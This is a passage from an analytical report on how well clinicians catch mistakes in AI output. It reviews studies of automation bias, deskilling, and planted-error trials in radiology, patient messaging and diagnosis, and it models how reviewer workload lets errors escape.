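In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. If dull work had been the cause, these participants should have done worst, since they had nothing else to do. People missed the failures only when other work competed for their attention. Automation complacency therefore looks like a decision, probably an unconscious one, about where to direct attention. A physician with patients to see and an inbox to clear has competing work too, like the people who missed the failures.

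In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants fly a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others with only the ordinary instruments. Participants with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, and they missed events that the aid failed to flag (omission errors). Many also followed the aid when it was wrong (commission errors), even though the other instruments contradicted it and they knew from their training that those instruments were always right.

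Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, brought together research on complacency and automation bias. They argue that the two overlap and that both come from how people distribute attention. A person who trusts the aid looks at the raw information less often, and so misses what the aid leaves out. Someone who does look may still not take it in, because the aid has already supplied an answer. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice or instructions alone don't remove them. Emailing physicians a reminder to read drafts carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough of a safeguard.

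Trust can reinforce itself. Suppose a physician handles 100 drafts a day, two of them wrong, and always catches the error in a wrong draft if they open the chart.

1. In the first week the physician opens every chart and finds ten errors in 500 drafts. The tool is right 98% of the time, and it begins to seem safe to skip some.
2. In the second week the physician opens half the charts and finds five errors. The tool appears to have improved.
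3. A month later the physician opens one chart in ten and finds a single error all week. One error in 500 drafts hardly seems worth looking for, so the physician checks even less.

The tool's error rate has stayed at 2%, but nine of the ten errors each week now reach patients. The physician mistakenly compares the errors found with all the drafts handled instead of only the drafts checked. One error in 50 checked drafts is still 2%. Few people count the drafts they check, and an inbox doesn't display that number.

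Bad outcomes should break the loop, but they often appear late or somewhere else. A patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen goes to an emergency room, where the staff may not know that an AI drafted the advice. Some of the trust is also justified. If a physician has properly checked 300 drafts and found no errors, an error rate above 1% is unlikely, because a tool with a rate that high would produce 300 correct drafts in a row less than 5% of the time. Trust becomes complacency when the physician continues to relax after the checking has stopped, or relies on a record built on simple messages to judge complicated ones.

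### When a check isn't worth the reviewer's time

Nothing so far assumes that the reviewer has thought about whether to check. But a reviewer who did think about it carefully might also stop. A check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm avoided > cost of the check

The ibuprofen reply again serves as an example, with invented but plausible figures. Opening the chart takes two minutes, which costs $5 at $150 an hour. One draft in 500 contains a harmful error, the check catches 70% of those errors, and each one missed does $10,000 of harm on average. The check is therefore worth 0.002 × 0.7 × $10,000, or $14. That exceeds its $5 cost, so the check should be made, and it would remain worthwhile until harmful errors were rarer than about one in 1,400 drafts.

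The patient bears most of that harm, however, while the physician spends the two minutes checking, often in the evening. Suppose the physician's own share of the harm, in complaints, investigations and guilt, is a tenth of the total. The check is then worth $1.40 to the physician but still costs $5, so skipping it is reasonable from the physician's point of view. Across a health system that sends a million such replies a year, skipping the check saves $5 million of physicians' time but lets through 1,400 harmful errors that checking would have caught, causing $14 million of harm.

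Making physicians more conscientious wouldn't entirely solve this. Suppose a physician cares about harm to the patient as much as the patient does, and only one in 5,000 of the tool's drafts is harmful. Checking a draft is then worth $1.40 to everybody, and skipping the check is right. Then a software update cuts the tool's connection to the medication list, and one draft in 20 becomes harmful. Each check is now worth $350, but a physician who has stopped checking has no way of finding out. The whole clinic can learn from occasional checks whether the tool still works, but a reviewer who considers one draft at a time overlooks that value, so someone has to pay for those checks deliberately.

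This account is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and physicians don't actually multiply probabilities as they work through messages. But it fits the 1993 flight simulation quite well, where people checked the machine when monitoring was their only task and checking took no attention away from other work. It also predicts that reviewers will check more when a check is quick or the stakes are obvious, which a theory of tired attention alone would not predict.

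### How the causes combine

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the evidence and then recognize that something is wrong. Trust in the machine and the effort of checking mostly affect whether the reviewer looks, while the rarity of errors mostly affects whether a reviewer who looks at one calls it an error. Because both steps have to succeed, the chance of catching an error is the chance of looking multiplied by the chance of recognizing the error after looking.

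Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and its reviewer opens the chart for 80% of drafts and recognizes 80% of the errors in them. The reviewer catches 32 errors and misses 18. A new version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, but the reviewer relaxes, opens 10% of charts and recognizes half the errors in those drafts. The reviewer now catches one error and misses 19, so patients are slightly worse off even though the AI makes fewer than half as many errors. A less drastic change in the reviewer's behavior would have left patients better off. A clinic therefore can't tell how safe the AI and reviewer are together from the AI's accuracy alone.

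Each cause can also strengthen the others. A reviewer judges how rare errors are by how many turn up, so one who opens fewer charts will think errors are rarer than they are and will want stronger evidence before flagging one. A reviewer who recognizes fewer errors also gets less out of each check. In the ibuprofen example, if the chance of catching an error fell from 70% to 20%, the check would be worth $4, less than its $5 cost, even counting all the harm to the patient. A tired physician is then more likely to drop the check than to improve it, although improving it would be the sensible response.

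The next section covers trials that test how far this happens to clinicians by deliberately giving them wrong AI advice.

### Do reviewers lose the skill as well?

Bainbridge's argument also implies that reviewers who leave the work to a machine will eventually be unable to do it themselves. The best-known evidence in medicine is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centers had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

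The AI was switched off in these examinations, so the doctors can't have been just deferring to it, but a before-and-after comparison leaves room for other explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Yet the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection rather than lowered it. However, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

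Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall, which would be harmless as long as hospitals have them keep practising without AI. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their own study was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

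A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no real change between their first and last rates. Both groups' results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

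Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital planning to remove its AI, but a reviewer normally works with the AI every day, as the Polish doctors did. In a Japanese study closer to that situation, by Okumura and colleagues, doctors had AI for some colonoscopies over three years. Their detection in the others did not decline, though three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

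## How often do clinicians catch an AI's mistakes?

Researchers can measure how often clinicians catch an AI's mistakes by giving them AI output they know is wrong. In studies published since 2023, clinicians caught between about a sixth and three fifths of the wrong outputs. The tasks and the definition of a catch varied a lot between studies, but a catch usually meant that the clinician gave the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

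When a clinician and the AI both get a case wrong, the clinician may have followed the AI, or may have found the case too hard and would have got it wrong alone. Researchers need a comparison with clinicians working without AI to distinguish the two, and some of the best-known trials didn't include one.

### Mistakes about images

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was an AI's, although no working AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

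Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience evidently helps, but even the best group misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms these radiologists would have graded correctly alone.

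A 2023 pilot study of a similar task, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, gives a rough idea. Radiologists made the correct decision 61% of the time when they didn't consult the AI, 78% when its suggestion was correct and 28% when its suggestion was wrong. If the decisions were equally difficult, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points and a correct one raised it by about 17. Since 73% of the suggestions were correct, radiologists were slightly more accurate with the AI overall, at 65%. When they disagreed with it, they were wrong 70% of the time, so telling them to override it more often would probably have made them less accurate.

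A larger trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, did measure unaided performance. Several hundred hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time without AI and about 76% with a sound AI model. Accuracy fell to 61.7% with a deliberately biased model, which supplied three of the six AI predictions.

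Wrong predictions therefore lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while good ones raised it by about three. At those rates, an AI would have to be right about 80% of the time to help these clinicians more than it hurt them. Some clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, based on the X-ray image. These explanations raised accuracy with the biased model only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, although regulators have recommended explanations to help users spot a model's errors.

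A missing alert can mislead a reviewer too. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the tool failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases. The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Misses of this kind are called omission errors. Case difficulty can't explain the drop, because the same readers examined the same cases both times.

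Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. A change that small seems unlikely to account for most of the 32-point drop, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The tool's false alarms did less damage. In the 14 cases where it marked only harmless areas, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool shows a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the three marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that mammogram without the tool, and two did with it.

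### Mistakes in writing

For the physician with 100 draft replies, the closest test is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts to review and edit. Four drafts had serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
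- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot and needed urgent care
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

Of 20 physicians who reviewed AI-generated drafts, between 13 and 15 failed to fix each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average and that one physician caught all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

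Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have assumed that this second group had checked the draft carefully.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, which matters more for some errors than for others. A physician working alone might also have missed the blood clot, but would have had less reason to give a drug the wrong name.

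*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians did worse. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, or fabricated statements, in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes for the simulated patient were higher. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers check harder when a mistake would be more serious, although a mistake about a simulated patient has no consequences for the reviewer.

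Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

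Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning, including their list of possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% when the advice was unaltered and 73.3% when it was flawed in three of the six cases, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the second group did as well on the three cases with sound advice as the first group did on average, it scored about 62% on the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians who read the flawed advice may have scored even lower.

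*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course. Without untrained physicians for comparison, the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, tests a different remedy, which belongs with the redesigned review tasks discussed later.

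### Noticing that the AI has stopped working

A reviewer who misses single mistakes might still notice when an AI breaks down altogether. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, all of whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations.

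Participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. The AI alone was right 90% of the time in the first ten, so participants would have done better there by approving everything. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of its mistakes, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin.

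Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had. Anyone who knew the correct answers would have noticed a breakdown this severe, but participants got no feedback, and reviewers in clinics often get none either.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing. In the last ten recordings they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, although one would expect cognitive forcing to protect them from the AI's mistakes. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so they must have been changing correct answers after seeing the AI's.

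This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and the gap in that last block is about 1.7 standard errors, calculated from the spread of scores, so it could be chance. But there is no sign that judging first helped. Participants also lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

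Feedback doesn't necessarily fix this. According to a report that circulated in 2026, 223 physicians kept trusting an AI to choose treatments even though their patients' outcomes contradicted it. The figure comes from Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, and combines two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. AI labels marked half of them as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones, withholding a useful drug from nearly half of the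 second group.

The evidence that the physicians ignored was limited. On average, a physician treated about 27 "high" patients, of whom 19 would recover, and 17 "low" patients, of whom 12 would. The recovery rates are the same, but with so few patients even a statistician couldn't rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points, so it was quite reasonable to give the label some weight. Vinas and colleagues concede that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference by doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had been trained to follow protocols.

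The physicians' mistakes in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The drug did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labeled "high" and 37% of those labeled "low". On a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 0, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. The labels caused the difference between the two ratings. Believing the drug worked at all is a more general human mistake, common when most patients get better anyway.

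The table sets the main trials side by side.

| Trial | Participants and task | Wrong AI outputs | Result when the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists grading mammograms | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience | 80% to 82% correct when the AI was right |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Several hundred clinicians diagnosing breathing failure | 3 of 6 | 62% correct | 73% correct without AI |
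| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians editing draft replies | 4 of 18 | A third of faulty drafts fixed | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 | Average score of 73%, counting all six cases | 85% with unaltered advice |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 screening readers examining mammograms | 28 of 60 | 39% of the cancers that the AI missed | 71% of the same cancers without AI |
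| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and students judging heart sounds | 1 in 10, rising to 10 in 10 | 58% correct in the last ten | 81% correct in the first ten |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians deciding whom to treat | Meaningless labels on all 60 patients | Drug given 34 and 42 points more often to "high" patients | Same recovery rates for both labels |

Jabbour's and Chen's trials give the best estimates of the harm from a wrong output, 11 and 32 points respectively, because both compare it with no AI. The 60-point gap for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists is larger, but it includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones.

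### Is this a bias toward machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling such results automation bias. They argue that the trials show the ordinary effect of wrong information, which would mislead a doctor whatever its source. Qazi's trial is open to this objection because it compares wrong and right advice from the same chatbot. A physician given the same wrong diagnosis by a trusted colleague might have done just as badly.

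To test whether physicians are misled more by an AI than by a person, a trial would need a group who got the same wrong advice, in the same words, but believed that it came from a human colleague. It would also need a group with no advice. Suppose physicians were right in 80% of cases with no advice, 68% with the colleague's wrong advice and 65% with the AI's. Wrong advice in general would then account for 12 of the 15 percentage points lost, and believing that it came from an AI would account for the other three. Each source should also give correct advice in some cases. If physicians followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, they would be relying on it more overall, which is sensible if it is usually more accurate than a colleague.

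Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a similar design in *Do as AI say*. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, with written advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both radiologists and other physicians much less accurate, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to their accuracy.

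Radiologists were right in about half of the misleading cases, and the other physicians were right in about 38%. Among the radiologists, 28% got both misleading cases right, 28% got both wrong, and the rest got one right. Radiologists also rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much, so asking reviewers how much they trust a tool is a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

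In an earlier study, from 2025, Vinas and colleagues ran their treatment task with members of the public, without describing the labels as an AI's. Those participants showed the same pattern as the physicians.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* provides some evidence on the other side. This follow-up used the 2021 materials but only the correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. That suggests the AI label can make people rely on advice more, which would reduce their accuracy when the advice is wrong. Neither X-ray experiment had a group without advice.

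The objection is probably right about most of the effect in these trials. Strictly defined, automation bias concerns how people search for evidence, and nearly all of the trials recorded only people's answers. Chen's team recorded the search itself, and it barely changed. But a hospital that relies on review to catch wrong outputs has the same problem whatever the effect is called. The problem may be worse with a machine, even if people treat advice from machines and colleagues alike. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, while software can show them its answer first, on every case.

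The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians are too easily swayed by any confident advice, a course on how AI models fail won't help much.

### Would clinicians do better or worse at work?

The trials contain far more mistakes than most real systems make. In several, between 22% and 50% of the outputs were wrong. By contrast, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 AI responses. This difference probably makes the trials overstate the share of mistakes that clinicians catch. Because of the prevalence effect, clinicians would probably catch a smaller share when mistakes are rarer, and a physician who sees several blunders in an hour has good reason to become suspicious.

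Simulations like Biro's overstate how many mistakes reach patients, because real systems make fewer mistakes. At the error and miss rates in Biro's simulation, about 148 of every 1,000 messages would reach patients with a mistake. At an error rate of 3.4%, only about 28 would, even if physicians missed five sixths of the faulty messages instead of two thirds.

The gap between planted and real error rates also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. If the hallucinations were spread evenly, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worse notes, which would lower that share, and only 44% of them could have affected the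 patient's diagnosis or care. Still, for a reviewer who signs whole notes, an error in every fifth document may not be so unrealistic.

Testing clinicians on written cases can make the estimate too low or too high. Physicians at work can catch mistakes more easily because they can question the patient, open the chart or remember last month's visit, and they know that a mistake could harm a real person. But they also have other patients waiting, and taking part in a study probably makes people more careful than usual. The mammogram readers in Evans and colleagues' experiment missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so real stakes don't guarantee better performance.

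Clinicians may also find it harder to disagree with an AI when its findings go into a patient's record. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study with chest X-rays, wrong AI results influenced radiologists more when they believed the results would be kept in the patient's file than when they believed the results would be deleted. Deference may therefore be more common in hospitals that keep the AI's findings on file than in laboratory studies that keep no file.

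The most reassuring result comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, checked whether physicians who had a chatbot's help were copying its assessments. Software could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians who had no chatbot, so they evidently weren't adopting its assessments wholesale. But the comparison measured copying in general, and it doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

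Clinicians probably catch more mistakes in short sessions than they would after months with the same tool. Biro's physicians reviewed 18 messages and Qazi's worked for 75 minutes, so they had little time to become complacent. But long use could also teach reviewers where a tool tends to fail, and no short trial can measure that. Vinas's physicians learned little from 60 patients even with immediate feedback, which is discouraging, although 60 patients is not many.

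A newer model would have changed little in these experiments. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and Schlicker and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024. But Qazi's team wrote the errors into GPT-4o's advice, Schlicker's team set the AI's answers by hand, and Dratsch's radiologists had no real AI. In a clinic, a newer model should make fewer mistakes, and the obvious ones will probably disappear first. The remaining mistakes will look more like correct answers, so reviewers may well catch a smaller share of them.

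## What happens to review as the number of decisions per person rises?

The main trials with planted mistakes gave each clinician at most 60 cases. An employer that buys AI to save labor may want one reviewer to handle hundreds or thousands of cases a day. Researchers have studied heavier loads mostly in people who watch heart monitors or read scans, usually without AI. In most of these studies, people did worse as the load rose, but how much worse is unclear.

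### Heart monitors and brain scans

In many hospitals, sensors send heart patients' rhythms to a remote bank of screens, where a technician or nurse watches for dangerous changes and calls the ward. One person may watch 16 to 72 patients, according to Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*. The job resembles live supervision of AI conversations, since almost nothing needs action but a real emergency needs an immediate response.

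*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) describes a randomized trial with 42 cardiac monitor watchers. Each spent four hours in a simulation monitoring 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients while documenting events and making phone calls, as they would at work. One simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The more patients participants watched, the longer they took to report it. Those with 48 patients failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group.

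Because the researchers assigned the loads at random, the load very likely caused the delays. But each group had only eight or nine people, so the trial doesn't establish that 40 patients is safe. Some hospitals also assign 72 patients per person, 50% more than the heaviest load tested. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) later ran simulated emergencies in working hospital units. Nurses who felt busier responded more slowly, but how experienced they were made no difference.

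In the most direct test of speed in reading scans, which was small, five radiologists at a teaching hospital each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and 12 similar scans at twice that pace. Major misses rose from six in 60 scans (10%) at the normal pace to 16 in 60 (27%) at the faster one. The English mammogram readers detected as many cancers as before when they sped up, but they had chosen to do so and could save the time on easy images, which a radiologist who has to read everything twice as fast can't do.

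Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, studied 643 errors made in reading brain and spine scans during seven years of ordinary work at a US academic hospital. They compared the errors with the number of scans the radiologist had read that shift. Shifts of 19 scans or fewer had 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans, while shifts of 67 to 90 scans had 3.03, about 2.3 times as many (126% higher, not 226% as the paper states). The rate appeared to drop again above 90 scans, but few shifts were that busy.

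Error rates differ much more per shift than per scan. At those per-scan rates, a radiologist who reads 19 scans a shift makes a known error about once in 39 shifts, while one who reads 80 makes one about every four shifts. Known errors are therefore more than nine times as frequent with about four times the workload.

These figures include only errors that someone found, mainly when a radiologist corrected a report or a colleague reread a randomly chosen scan. Ivanovic and colleagues also didn't adjust for the length of the shift or the difficulty of the scans. Radiologists read more scans and get more tired on a 12-hour shift, which would exaggerate the effect of load, but busy shifts probably contain more simple scans, which would hide some of it.

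The effect of reading speed is even harder to judge from ordinary work. In an earlier study by Ivanovic's group, summarized by Medical Xpress (2023), errors were more common on busier shifts but also in scans that took longer to read, presumably because difficult scans both take longer and produce more mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that CT scans with a discrepancy had taken 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 minutes for those without. The comparison included only 27 CT scans, and reporting times varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

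### When software sends too many warnings

Doctors have long used software that requires more responses than they can think about. Electronic records display warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of them. The usual explanation, "alert fatigue", can mean either that doctors have too many alerts to deal with at once or that they gradually stop noticing alerts they have seen before.

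Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the two using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower. On that pattern, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell as the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient rose.

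The clinicians who saw more patients in a year did not accept fewer reminders, which is evidence against a simple effect of workload. But a yearly total is a crude measure of workload, since someone who works two days a week can be very busy on both. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly launched reminders and found that acceptance did not decline over time. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the evidence on habituation is mixed.

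Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that only one of 22 systematic reviews on clinical alerts gave a working definition of alert fatigue. Most just counted alerts, acceptances or overrides, even though clinicians can be wrong to accept an alert or right to dismiss one. Ray and colleagues suggest looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses, which requires someone to judge which alerts deserved a response.

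Doctors may dismiss alerts and rubber-stamp drafts for the same reason, even though dismissing an alert means disagreeing with the software and approving a draft means agreeing with it. If busy people choose whichever button lets them move on, an inbox where "send" is the quickest option would produce approvals as reliably as an alert with a "dismiss" button produces dismissals.

### Ten seconds to check an AI's estimate

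The closest test of human review of AI output under time pressure comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The staff did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a real model that did well on about half the images and badly on many others.

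An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. Nineteen of these switches happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so hurrying people did not make them more frequent. The wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with 19 cases in each condition, that difference could be chance.

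The evidence is stronger that people relied on the AI more when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0, for keeping one's own estimate, to 1, for adopting the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own first estimate did. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

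Relying on the AI was often sensible. With the countdown, people's estimates were off by an average of 15.3 points without the AI and 12.2 with it. At the 25% threshold, however, 38 answers went from right to wrong with the AI, and only 29 went from wrong to right. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

A countdown on 20 images is also quite different from a long queue, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. None of the studies described here raised the number of AI decisions per clinician into the thousands, so the effect of such loads has to be estimated from what is known about smaller ones.

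### A simple model of escaped errors

Suppose a reviewer divides a working day of T seconds equally among N decisions, so each gets T/N seconds. The AI gets a share e of the decisions wrong, and the reviewer's chance of catching an error is d, which depends on the time available. Then:

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d(T/N))

More time should help, but with diminishing returns. Radiologists given a second or less to look at a chest X-ray miss more cancers than those given four seconds, while in some experiments four seconds is about as good as unlimited time. A curve with roughly this shape is:

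d(t) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−t/30))

Here t is the number of seconds spent on a decision. This reviewer catches 57% of errors in 30 seconds and 78% in a minute, and can never catch more than 90%. The curve is a standard one in search theory, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a version of it for people who check AI drafts. The numbers 0.9 and 30 are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this kind of work. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and an eight-hour day without breaks (28,800 seconds), the results are:

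| Decisions in the day | Seconds each | AI errors | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 57.6 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 50 | 7.9 | 42 |

Going from 100 decisions to 1,000 multiplies the errors that escape review by about 44, because the AI makes ten times as many errors and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 adds 40 AI errors, but the reviewer catches only about two more. This reviewer will never catch more than about nine errors a day, however long the queue gets, because review time is limited.

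The result depends most on the 30-second figure. If errors were much quicker to spot, as in a reply about clinic hours, the figure might be five seconds, and the reviewer would miss only about one of the ten errors in 1,000 decisions. If finding an error meant searching a chart, the figure might be two minutes, and the reviewer would miss about eight of the ten.

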